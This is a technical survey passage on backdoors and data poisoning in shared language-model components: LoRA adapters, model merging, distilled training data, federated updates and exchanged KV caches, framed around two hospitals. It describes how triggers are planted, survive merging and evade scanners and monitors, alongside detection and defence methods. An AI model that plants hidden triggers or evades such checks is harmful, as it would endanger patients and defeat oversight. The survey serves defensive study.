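An attacker needs little data to train such behaviour. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained adapters to sort prompts into attacks on an AI system and harmless requests. Lelle added 25 poisoned examples to 546 ordinary ones. Each was an attack prompt that was labelled harmless and began with a trigger, a reference to one numbered internet standard. The adapter then labelled every attack in the test set that carried the trigger as harmless. It sorted 95.7% of ordinary test prompts correctly, the same as an adapter trained without the poisoned examples. Ten poisoned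 examples had almost no effect when the underlying model had 1.5 billion weights, but 15 were enough to plant the behaviour when it had 7 billion.

### Why ordinary tests miss it

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train a loan-approval model. The bank tests the model on applications it has held back, which gives a good estimate of average accuracy. But the company could have built in a backdoor that approves any application whose loan amount ends in certain digits. Those digits would almost never come up in the test.

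Similarly, if the trigger occurs in one in a million of a hospital's clinical notes, a test on 10,000 notes has about a 1% chance of including it. Even if the test includes it, the tester would see one missing allergy, which looks like an ordinary mistake.

A tester who suspects a backdoor still has to guess what triggers it. Lelle's adapter reacted to 96% of prompts that cited any standard in the same series, but to only 17% of those with similar citations from other bodies, so a tester who tried only the second kind would have seen few reactions. Triggers can also be topics, dates or several short phrases spread over a conversation.

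Comparing a few outputs with those of a trusted model is also weak evidence. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, added a backdoor to a model with 2.78 billion weights by changing about 0.0002% of its values. On eight reference prompts, the altered model's most likely next word matched the original's at every position tested. Comparing the two sets of weights directly did show the change. Alder could make that comparison for its base model but not for Birch's adapter, because no clean copy of the adapter exists.

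### What merging and further training do to a backdoor

If Alder adds one adapter to its base model at full strength, the merged model gives the same outputs as before, apart from rounding. A backdoor therefore keeps working. Combining several fine-tuned models is different. In the simplest method, with θ₀ as the base weights and τ₁ and τ₂ as the changes that two senders made to them, the merged weights are:

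θ = θ₀ + *w*₁τ₁ + *w*₂τ₂

If Alder gives Birch's change a weight of one half, the backdoor is half as strong and may no longer alter the answer. *BadJudge* (2025) reports that merging can dilute a backdoor in this way when the compromised model's share is small.

Attackers can design backdoors to survive merging, so dilution is not a dependable defence. Merging can even increase a backdoor's effect on tasks the attacker did not target. In *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026), one attack's trigger changed answers on such tasks at an average rate of 55.58% before merging and 69.64% after.

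A backdoor can also become active only after a merge. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes models that refused harmful requests with or without the trigger. After a merge with other safe models, the trigger made the combined model comply. The attacker had trained the published model to be just on the refusing side of the boundary between refusing and complying, and the other models' changes pushed it across. The attacker did not need to know which models the victim would merge it with, but all the models had to share a base model.

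Chen and colleagues argue that ordinary training is unlikely to leave a model in such a position by accident. A receiver that merges packets must still allow for a deliberate attack, so they recommend auditing before and after the merge. For Alder, this means treating each new combination of adapters as a new packet.

Alder cannot rely on further training on its own notes to remove a backdoor. In the rank-1 example, training changes *b* in proportion to *a*·*x*, which is close to zero for every note without the trigger, so *b* hardly changes however many clean notes Alder uses. Larger models are less simple, but experiments on them have had similar results. According to Microsoft, earlier work at Anthropic found that a range of safety training methods failed to remove backdoors. Matsuoka concludes that ordinary safety training does not dependably clean a model, though specialised removal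 methods can help. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) notes in its review of earlier attacks that fine-tuning can itself trigger a backdoor.

### A theoretical limit on detection

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that there are backdoors that no efficient test can detect, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. They gave one proof for testers who can only run the model and another for testers who can also read its weights.

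The proof for testers who can only run the model applies to any classifier. The attacker adds a check for a digital signature hidden in small details of the input, and the output changes when the signature is valid. For these testers, finding even one input on which the altered and original models differ would be as hard as forging a signature. Seeing some inputs that trigger the change would not help them make new ones.

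The stronger proof is closer to Alder's situation because Alder has the adapter's weights. In this proof, the attacker follows the normal training procedure on the normal data and tampers only with the procedure's random numbers. No efficient test can tell the resulting model from a clean one, even given the weights and the training data. The proof covers two simple kinds of network. For one, it assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. For the other, it assumes that a faint pattern is hard to find in noisy data.

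*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) lists later proofs for some pretrained image models and some deeper networks. None covers an adapter for a language model like Birch's, but they mean that no detector can be guaranteed to find every backdoor in every kind of network.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that the limit does not apply when the attacker works only through the labels of poisoned training data. Let S be a set of texts, each labelled by whether it contains the trigger. The attacker trains on S and gets a model that misbehaves on triggered texts:

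*h*(*x*) = 1 if the model trained on S misbehaves on *x*, and 0 otherwise

This *h* recognises the trigger, so the attacker's training procedure also learns the trigger. A defender with as many labelled examples could learn it by running the same procedure. An attacker therefore cannot use labels to install a trigger that is too hard for anyone to learn.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker could install a simple secret rule and the defender could recover it, but neither did better than chance when the rule was cryptographically hard.

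Alder lacks labelled examples of an unknown trigger. Kaneko's proof also does not cover attackers who set the weights directly. A dishonest Birch could do this by putting any numbers it likes in the file, so the proof is more relevant when Birch is honest but someone has poisoned its training data.

### Reconstructing the trigger

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that needs only the model's files. The scanner relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the training examples that created the backdoor.

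The scanner first gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it generate text. It does this with 510 settings, and the outputs often include pieces of the poisoned training data. The scanner then looks for strings that recur in these outputs.

Next, the scanner puts each candidate string in front of ordinary prompts and measures three effects. When the string is a real trigger, the model mostly processes it separately from the rest of the prompt. The model's output becomes less varied and differs sharply from its output without the trigger. The scanner ranks the candidates by a score that combines these three measurements. It doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because part of one is often enough to set off the backdoor.

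According to Matsuoka's summary, the scanner found 36 of 41 fixed-output backdoors and raised no alarms on 13 clean models. It also found most of the six backdoors that made a model write insecure code. The models had 270 million to 14 billion weights.

A backdoor with a fixed output is the easiest for the scanner to detect, because the model's answers become almost identical once the trigger appears. The allergy backdoor would produce a different, mostly correct answer for each note, so the scanner might well miss it.

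Broad triggers also weaken the method. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. Of 512 texts sampled from the model, one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The test covered only the idea that a model leaks its trigger, and it used simpler sampling than the full scanner does. But the scanner cannot score a trigger that never appears in the leaked text.

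### Judging an adapter by its weights

Operators of a registry with thousands of adapters might prefer to check them without running any model. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that measures the shape of the change an adapter makes to a model's weights.

Any matrix BA can be split into separate directions, each with a strength called a singular value. A simple backdoor tends to concentrate its strength in one direction. One of the detector's measures is the strongest direction's share of the total:

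E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σᵣ)

An adapter with strengths 4, 3, 2 and 1 has E = 0.4, while one with 9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has E = 0.9. The detector takes five such measures from each of four matrices in one layer, which gives 20 numbers per adapter. A standard statistical model then learns to separate clean adapters from poisoned ones.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained the detector on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each of three model families. It then correctly classified all 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters in a separate test set. However, the poisoned adapters used only two kinds of trigger, and their makers were not trying to avoid the detector.

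Lelle's experiments suggest that this kind of check may not carry over to other models. A different weight measure separated clean and poisoned adapters perfectly on a model with 1.5 billion weights, but on one with 7 billion its score fell to 0.65, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The random starting point of the training had changed the weights more than the poison had. The alarm threshold set for rank-16 adapters missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32.

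Lelle had more success with a detector that runs the model and checks whether any of a set of opening phrases changes its answers. The threshold set on the smaller model also worked on the larger one. Even when none of the phrases resembled the trigger, the detector found 83–87% of the poisoned adapters with no false alarms. But one of its two measures failed completely on a trigger made of common words.

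Khilar's method goes further and tries to read the trigger from the weights. For each word or word fragment in the vocabulary, it calculates how strongly the fine-tuning changed the early layers' response. It then compares this score with the scores from several clean models:

*z* = (score − average clean score) / spread of clean scores

The comparison is necessary because all fine-tuning strengthens some of the same responses. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 candidates. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested.

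But a clean model can get a high score just because its owner trained it differently. Khilar set the alarm threshold using models trained at one learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Two of six other clean models set off the alarm, and both had been trained at a quarter of that rate. After Khilar rescaled every model's changes to a typical size, none of the six set off the alarm, and the method still detected every backdoored model in that experiment. Birch's hospital will probably not use the same training settings as Alder's, so Alder would need this correction to avoid rejecting clean adapters.

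Khilar's models had at most about 500 million weights. The method finds a trace of the trigger, not the mechanism that makes the trigger work. The trigger still worked 97% of the time after Khilar restored all the weights the method examined to their original values. A separate edit to the weights, built from the recovered word, removed the backdoor.

### Watching the adapter while it runs

Alder may want to use an adapter it cannot clear. *LoRAScan* (Obidov and Guo, 2026) proposes keeping the adapter and rejecting any prompt that seems to trigger a backdoor. The method monitors the output of matrix A, which in the rank-1 example is the number *a*·*x*.

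Before deployment, LoRAScan runs a small set of clean prompts and selects the 5% of the adapter's matrices that respond most steadily. For each new prompt, it takes the largest response M at any word and the average response *m* over all the words, and calculates:

*s* = M × log(1 + M/*m*)

If the largest response is 10 and the average is 1, the score is about 24. If the average rises to 8, the score drops to about 8, because the whole prompt produces strong responses and no single word stands out. LoRAScan rejects a prompt whose combined score is far above the normal range.

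Obidov and Guo tested 75 backdoored adapters across five model families. LoRAScan rejected few clean prompts and 98.49% of the triggered ones, a rate at which about 15 of every 1,000 triggered prompts would still get through. The clean prompts came from general instruction datasets. Alder would therefore have to recalibrate LoRAScan on clinical notes, where a rare drug name might cause a harmless spike, and have someone read the notes it rejects.

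This works only if the adapter stays separate from the base model. Obidov and Guo found that general detectors, which examine the merged model, do worse because merging dilutes the signal. This gives Alder another reason not to merge an adapter it has doubts about.

### How many clean adapters a scan could flag

Backdoored adapters are probably rare, so false alarms can far outnumber real detections even when the false-alarm rate is modest. Microsoft's scanner raised no alarms on 13 clean models. If it flagged each clean model with probability *p*, the chance of no alarms would be (1 − *p*)¹³, which is 5% when *p* is 20.6%. The test is therefore consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 21%, at the 95% confidence level.

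Suppose a registry holds 10,000 adapters and 10 of them have backdoors. If the scanner does as well as it did on fixed outputs, it will catch about nine. At the highest compatible rate, it would also flag about 2,000 clean adapters, so fewer than 1 in 200 of the flagged adapters would be bad. The true rate may be far lower, but 13 models are too few to show it. The same calculation for other tests with no false alarms gives:

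| Detector | Clean models or adapters tested | Highest compatible false-alarm rate | Possible false alarms among 9,990 clean adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khilar, after rescaling | 6 | 39% | About 3,930 |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 13 | 21% | About 2,060 |
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, for each model family | 50 | 5.8% | About 580 |
| A hypothetical larger test | 3,000 | 0.1% | About 10 |

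These limits assume that the clean models in the test resemble those in the registry. Khilar's result with different learning rates shows how easily that assumption can fail.

Some scanners use a middle category instead of giving a firm verdict, which can hide a failure to distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. Tanveer's scanner labelled four of five backdoored models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious". It also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious", so users could not tell the fifth backdoored model from the clean ones by its label.

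A reconstructed trigger is more useful than a label because the receiver can test it. If adding the string to ordinary notes makes allergies disappear from the answers, Alder has found a real fault. A hospital that imports three adapters a year can investigate every alarm this way by hand, but a registry with 2,000 alarms would need to automate the work.

### Known test backdoors and unknown ones

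Researchers made nearly all the backdoors in these tests, so the detection rates apply to kinds of attack they already knew. The rates are reasonable evidence that a scanner would catch someone who copied a published attack, but much weaker evidence that it would catch someone who tested a packet against the same scanner before sending it. Khilar found that an attacker who knew the detection method could evade it without making the backdoor less effective or the model less accurate.

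Knowing the answer in advance can also make a method look more practical than it is. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) compared a model's internal states before and after fine-tuning. One internal feature picked out 25% of the prompts containing the backdoor's trigger, with no false alarms. The figure is low partly because the test counted only the strongest 125 of 2,500 responses, while 500 prompts contained the trigger. More seriously, Kumar chose the best feature using labels that showed which prompts had the trigger, and a receiver looking for an unknown backdoor would not have those labels.

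Qin, Hua and colleagues instead assumed the harmful action was known and searched for the situation that triggered it. They recovered the trigger in simple test models but not in more realistic ones.

Some hidden behaviour might have no trigger to recover. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) describe "secret loyalties", in which a model works towards an attacker's goals in many situations. They did not think models were yet capable of this. They also describe backdoors that need several triggers at once, such as a type of computer code together with a company's name. A scanner that tries one short string at a time could miss these.

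A positive result is therefore more informative than a negative one, because Alder can confirm an alarm by reproducing the bad behaviour, while a clean scan only makes the known kinds of backdoor less likely.

### Certifying what an adapter cannot read

In *ServeGuard* (Dahlem and Vieira, 2026), the sender builds the adapter so that one kind of hidden channel cannot exist. The design includes a safety monitor, a program that watches part of the model's internal state, but an adapter could react to a part that the monitor doesn't cover. One type of monitor covers only 128 of the 768 dimensions in the internal state of GPT-2, an early language model. Checking the other 640 for activity does not expose a backdoor, because harmless adapters use them too.

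Let M now stand for the matrix that the monitor uses to read the internal state *x*. ServeGuard requires the adapter's matrix A to have the form:

A = CM

The adapter then adds BA*x* = BCM*x*. If the monitor cannot see a signal, M*x* is zero and the adapter adds nothing in response. Suppose the internal state has three numbers and the monitor reads the first two. An adapter with *a* = (2, 1, 0) meets the condition, but one with *a* = (0, 0, 1) fails because it reads the third number.

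The sender can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the equation holds without revealing A. Producing a proof took 6.4 to 48 seconds, and checking one took less than 0.35 seconds. On a model with about 500 million weights, adapters built this way kept 98–99% of their usual performance. The secrecy is mainly useful to a regulator or model hub that needs assurance without access to the sender's work. Alder needs the whole adapter to run it, so it could check the equation directly.

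The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The base model must be public, and the certificate does not cover a backdoor already inside it. The monitor must read the internal state through a fixed, published matrix, although it can then process the result in more complex ways. The machine that runs the model must load the certified adapter.

Even then, the certificate shows only that the adapter takes in nothing the monitor cannot read. The monitor may read a signal without recognising it as a trigger, so an adapter that removes drug allergies could still qualify. Birch would also have to train its adapter under this restriction from the start, because Dahlem and Vieira found that ordinary honest adapters fall far short of it.

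## Corruption through shared training data and model updates

Even if Alder refused every finished adapter, its model could still pick up hidden behaviour from Birch. Alder might train the model on examples that Birch's model wrote, or both hospitals might send updates to a server that combines them. Either way, the harmful weights appear only during training, so there is no finished component to scan beforehand.

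### How many poisoned documents are enough

Data poisoning means planting harmful examples in training data. Earlier work on the first stage of training usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, larger models are harder to attack because they train on more text, so the attacker has to supply more harmful examples.

To test this, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights each. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens (words or word fragments). An attack counted as successful if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text the rest of the time.

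The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on every size of model tested, even though the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard training set for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Alder therefore can't rely on mixing a bad batch with more of its own notes to make it safe. A larger model may not help either. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* compared 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights and found that the larger ones learned harmful behaviour from poisoned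 data more readily.

Small numbers of bad examples are also hard to find by sampling. If a shared set of 100,000 notes includes 250 poisoned ones, a reviewer who reads 1,000 at random has about an 8% chance of seeing none of them. If the set has a million notes and the same 250 are poisoned, the chance is about 78%.

The 250 figure is not a general threshold. Lelle needed only 25 examples to plant a backdoor in an adapter, and a subtle behaviour such as leaving out drug allergies might take more examples than gibberish does. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, they planted a backdoor that switched a model from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened it.

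### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, a "student" model picks up a trait from a "teacher" model through data that has no apparent connection with the trait, which makes it harder for a careful reader to notice than gibberish. Subliminal learning is a side effect of distillation, which companies can also use to copy a rival's model on a large scale.

Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, an openly shared model:

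1. They instructed the teacher to love a particular animal, then had it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discarded any answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, and kept 10,000 answers.
3. They trained the student, a fresh copy of the same model, on those answers by means of a LoRA adapter.
4. They put 50 questions to the student, such as "What is your favorite animal?", and collected 100 answers to each.

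The model named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training with a rank-32 adapter on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, it named the wolf in 50.4%.

A short calculation shows why a common origin matters. Suppose the teacher and the student start from the same weights, and the teacher's trait comes from a small change δ to those weights. For any text, let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ. If the student takes one small training step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by:

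Δ = ηJᵀJδ

Multiplying this by the teacher's own change shows whether the two point the same way:

δ·Δ = η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

The result is never negative, so the student moves towards the teacher or stays where it is, whatever the text is about. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the argument fails. Even when both models start with the same weights, the calculation does not show how far the student moves or whether the trait will appear in its answers.

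Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, traced the movement inside the models. An instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's internal state in a particular direction, which they measured as:

*v* = average of (state with the animal instruction − state with a neutral instruction)

Training on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's internal state in nearly the same direction. When the researchers removed *v* from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the students picked up almost none of the preference. The method also helped predict which traits would pass to students. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding *v* to an untrained model never produced the preference, and students did not learn it from the numbers either.

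Subliminal learning is fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it weakened when the adapter's rank was too low or too high, and disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation. The student that named the wolf in 50.4% of answers did so in only 12.9% without the system prompt used in training.

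Whether a trait passes between models also depends on the training algorithm. The calculation above assumes plain gradient descent, which failed to pass on the trait in Blank and colleagues' tests because a few very large gradients drowned out the signal. The effect appeared with Adam, a common algorithm that scales the step for each weight separately. According to Nature Asia's summary of the 2026 *Nature* paper by Cloud and colleagues, the original traits were simple, such as favourite animals and trees, and nobody yet knew how more complex traits might pass.

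These limits protect Alder less than they might seem to, because hospitals that exchange adapters must already share a base model, and they train with LoRA. Alder would probably also use the same system prompt in training and in daily work. If Alder wants Birch's model to write practice notes for it, it would be safer to train a student from a different model family.

Filtering out the signal would be difficult, even though a few tokens carry most of it. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) compared how likely each token was under a biased and a neutral instruction. On average, the five tokens with the largest differences in a sequence accounted for 71% of the total difference in one test and 67% in another. But a receiver can make this comparison only if it already knows which trait to look for.

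### Harmful data that passes screening

A related effect does cross between model families. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had teacher models give short answers to ordinary questions while subtly favouring a subject, such as the United Kingdom. Student models trained on the answers came to favour the subject too, even after filters had removed every detectable reference to it. Data from Google's Gemma 3 had this effect on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) links such transfer to the wide range of questions. Ordinary answers, unlike lists of numbers, can probably carry faint traces of meaning that any model can learn from.

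None of the 11 defences that Draganov and colleagues applied to the data reliably stopped the effect. These included using a model given an exact description of the attack to remove suspicious examples, and using a model to rewrite every answer. Testing the student after training sometimes revealed the problem, but worked less well when the behaviour appeared only after a trigger. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed in a test at Anthropic that training data can pass a monitor and still make a small model misaligned, meaning that it behaves in ways its developers did not intend.

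Diluting poisoned data with clean data has no consistent effect. In Draganov and colleagues' tests, the share of poisoned data mattered more than the number of poisoned examples: 2,000 in a set of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000. Adding clean data should therefore weaken this kind of poison, though it did little against the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) even reports that clean, contrasting examples strengthened a poison that had little effect alone. Alder does not know which kind of poison it might have received, so it cannot pick a safe mixing ratio.

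Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance records, checks on the dataset as a whole and tests of the trained model. A useful record for Alder would name the model that wrote the examples and the base model it was built on. Alder could also train one copy of its model with Birch's examples and one without, then put the same questions to both, including questions unrelated to clinical notes. The comparison could reveal a constant preference for one drug company, but it would miss a backdoor if none of the questions contained its trigger.

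### Averaging updates and limiting outliers

In federated learning, each participant changes the shared weights directly. The server usually combines the updates by federated averaging:

*G*ₜ = *G*ₜ₋₁ + *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ

Here *G*ₜ is the shared model after round *t*, *u*ᵢ is the change that participant *i* proposes, and *w*ᵢ is that participant's share of the training data.

Suppose five hospitals have equal amounts of data and propose changes of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.0 and 10 to one weight. The mean is 2.8, although four of the five proposed changes near 1. The fifth hospital can move the mean to any value. For example, sending 21 would make the mean 5.

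The median, the middle value after sorting, is 1.0. It stays there however large the fifth value becomes. A trimmed mean instead removes the *b* smallest and *b* largest of the *n* values and averages the others:

trimmed mean = (sum of the remaining values) / (*n* − 2*b*)

With *b* = 1, the server drops 0.9 and 10 and gets (1.0 + 1.0 + 1.1)/3 = 1.03. For a real model, it repeats either calculation for every weight.

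Krum compares whole updates and keeps the one that is closest to its neighbours. If the server expects at most *f* bad participants, it gives each update a score:

score(*i*) = sum of ‖*u*ᵢ − *u*ⱼ‖² over the *n* − *f* − 2 updates *u*ⱼ nearest to *u*ᵢ

In the example, with *f* = 1, each score covers the two nearest updates. Both updates of 1.0 score 0 + 0.01 = 0.01. The updates of 0.9 and 1.1 score 0.02 each, and the update of 10 scores 79.21 + 81 = 160.21. Krum therefore picks 1.0.

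The table shows how many bad participants each method can have before they can drag the result arbitrarily far from the honest updates.

| Method | Result in the example | Bad participants tolerated among *n* | Among 5 | Among 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.8 | None | 0 | 0 |
| Median | 1.0 | Fewer than half | 2 | 49 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.03 | Up to *b*, where *b* is less than half of *n* | 1, if *b* = 1 | 20, if *b* = 20 |
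| Krum | 1.0 | Up to *f*, where *n* is at least 2*f* + 3 | 1 | 48 |

These limits count participants, so they hold only if the registry keeps out the false identities of a Sybil attack.

An attacker who stays below the limit still has some influence. Suppose four honest hospitals send 0.6, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.4 for one weight, with a mean of 1.0. A malicious fifth hospital can make the median 0.9 by sending a very low value, or 1.1 by sending a very high one. Small shifts like this on many weights, repeated over many rounds, may be enough to plant a backdoor.

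Honest participants can also lose influence. The update of 10 might come from a children's hospital whose patients really are different, and all three alternatives to the mean would give it little or no weight. Krum discards the most because it keeps only one hospital's update per round.

### Secure aggregation hides the outlier

The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all require the server to see each update. Hospitals may not want that, because an update can reveal something about the patients whose notes produced it. Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the updates and nothing else about them.

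In a simple version, every pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. If the first and fifth hospitals agree on 37.2, the first sends 0.9 + 37.2 = 38.1 and the fifth sends 10 − 37.2 = −27.2. The server can't tell from either number what the original update was, but the two add up to 10.9, the same as 0.9 + 10. When every pair does this, the random numbers cancel and the server gets the correct total of 14.0.

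The server can calculate the mean of 2.8 from that total. But five hospitals that each sent 2.8 would produce the same total, so the measure that protects the honest hospitals' patients also keeps the server from detecting that the attacker's update was far from the rest.

### Checking updates without reading them

Several designs try to keep participants' updates private while still checking them. The simplest check is a limit on the size of each update. *ByzSFL* (2025) describes this limit as effective against outliers but hard to apply once participants encrypt their updates. A zero-knowledge proof can solve this by letting each participant prove that its update is within the limit without revealing it.

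With a limit of 1.5, the fifth hospital could no longer send 10, but it could still send 1.5, which would make the mean 1.1, or −1.5, which would make it 0.5. The check limits the damage from each update, but Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Armadillo* that malicious participants can still misreport anything within the permitted range.

The table follows Ma and colleagues' comparison of single-server designs. A round is one exchange of messages between the server and the participants. More rounds mean more time spent waiting for slow machines to respond.

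| Design | What the server can check | Rounds for one sum | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel | Any agreed rule | 4 | Doubling the number of participants quadruples each one's work |
| RoFL | Size | 6 | The process must stop if someone disrupts it |
| ACORN-detect | Size | 7 | The process must stop if someone disrupts it |
| ACORN-robust | Size | 9–13 with 1,000 participants | Many rounds |
| Armadillo | Size | 3 | About 1.6 times as much computing per participant as ACORN-robust |

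Stopping is a serious weakness because one hostile participant could prevent the training from ever finishing. Armadillo removes the bad participant's contribution and continues, and in some settings it computed a sum up to 8.9 times as fast as ACORN-robust. But its privacy proof assumes that the server follows the protocol, and its tests allowed for at most 5% malicious participants, a share that one dishonest hospital in a group of ten would exceed.

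*Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning* (2020) divides the work between two servers, which can apply existing robust methods without either one seeing a hospital's update. This allows stronger checks than a size limit, but does not protect privacy if the servers share what they hold. Ma and colleagues doubt that one organisation can keep two of its own servers properly separate, and note that using an outside operator adds engineering work and risk. *ByzSecAgg* (2023) also protects privacy while resisting bad participants, by computing on encoded data.

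Ten hospitals that know one another may be better off with a simpler arrangement, in which one server sees the updates and computes their median or trimmed mean, and a contract binds the server's operator. They could also require remote attestation of the server's software, which would protect privacy only as well as the hardware does. A system that trains on thousands of strangers' phones could not rely on contracts in this way, so secure aggregation is more useful there.

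### Attacks and defences under realistic conditions

*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 federated learning platforms. Only three include Krum or a similar defence against bad updates, and seven support secure aggregation. IBM's platform and Flower are the only two listed with both, though users may not be able to run them at the same time.

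The researchers argue that earlier studies exaggerated the danger by assuming that attackers control 20–50% of participants and take part in every round. In practice, a server often selects participants at random for each round. If it picks 10 of 100, an attacker would need to control about 70 of the 100 to be 99% sure of having at least four in a given round. An attacker who controls 10 would have none in about a third of rounds.

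Chen, Zhao and colleagues therefore tested six backdoor attacks under realistic conditions, with random selection, 1–10% malicious participants, uneven data and unreliable connections. Several attacks had succeeded almost every time on many of the datasets under the usual laboratory conditions, but results varied widely under the realistic ones. On Texas100, a collection of hospital discharge records, one attack stayed consistently effective while three others did much worse. On a set of shopping records, one attack reached a high success rate, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at the same point, which an operator would notice. Several attacks on images and text still worked well.

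These tests used plain averaging and no defences, so they do not show how much the median or Krum would have helped. Evidence on defences is also limited by artificial test conditions. Chen, Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which FedRecover, a method for repairing a poisoned model, did well on simple pictures of digits and clothing but faltered on more varied images.

The realistic conditions also fit phones better than hospitals. In a network of ten hospitals, the server would probably use every hospital's update in every round. One compromised hospital would then be 10% of the participants in every round, which is closer to the steady participation that the researchers consider unrealistic for phones. Such a network should test its defences against an attacker who is always present. It should also track the shared model's accuracy over many rounds, since sudden swings can indicate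 poisoning.

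## Live exchange of internal states and shared memories

Systems can also share knowledge while running, without further training. Suppose Birch's model has processed a long treatment guideline and Alder's model needs to answer questions about it. Birch could send a summary, which would omit details, or the full text, which Alder's model would have to process itself. If both hospitals run the same model, Birch can instead send its KV cache, and Alder's model can start answering at once.

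### What a cache contains

For each token *i* it reads, each layer of a model computes a key *k*ᵢ and a value *v*ᵢ, which are lists of numbers. To process a later token, the layer compares that token's query *q* with all the stored keys and takes a weighted average of the values:

output = *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ, where *w*ᵢ is proportional to exp(*q*·*k*ᵢ/√*d*)

Here *d* is the length of each key. The keys determine which parts of the text the model uses, and the values determine what it takes from them. Someone who alters the keys could make Alder's model overlook a warning in the guideline.

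Qwen3-4B, a small open model used in several of the experiments below, has 36 layers. Each layer stores eight keys and eight values per token, each made up of 128 numbers. At 2 bytes per number, one token takes up 147,456 bytes (2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2), compared with a few bytes as text. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes a method that sends the state of only one layer, which would cut this to about 4 KB.

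A text filter cannot check a cache because the cache contains millions of decimal numbers and no words. Software can partly reconstruct the original text from those numbers, so *LCGuard* (2026) proposes that the sender transform its cache before sharing it to make reconstruction harder.

### One compromised participant

Brito and Baquero tested cache exchange in a team where no member had all the evidence. Several specialist agents each read part of it and reported to a coordinator, which gave the final answer. The coordinator worked from short written statements in the text version and from the specialists' caches in the cache version, where the statements were included only for inspection.

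The cache team's answer exactly matched the correct one on 22 of 65 questions (0.338), compared with 15 (0.231) for the text team. This gap could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.015 to +0.231. A larger test, on 7,405 questions from another collection, gives stronger evidence of an advantage. The same model scored 0.450 with caches and 0.244 with text.

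The caches averaged about 279 MB per question in the smaller test. Brito and Baquero estimated from runs on one machine that the cache team would take 2.4 seconds per question and the text team 3.0 seconds. Sending 279 MB over a 1 gigabit per second connection would add about 2.2 seconds, so caches probably suit machines in the same data centre better than machines in distant hospitals.

The researchers then corrupted one specialist's cache but kept its written statement plausible. Two crude kinds of corruption cut the team's score from 0.323 to zero, while comparable attacks on the text team left its score at about 0.3. A specialist that argued for a chosen wrong answer did less damage, but the coordinator still gave that answer on 27 of the 65 questions.

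Checking the written statements helped little. With a verifier that rejected suspicious statements, the team scored at most 0.154 under the crude attacks. A filter that measured the size of the numbers in each cache did much better, catching the corrupted specialist on all 65 questions and rejecting no honest specialists.

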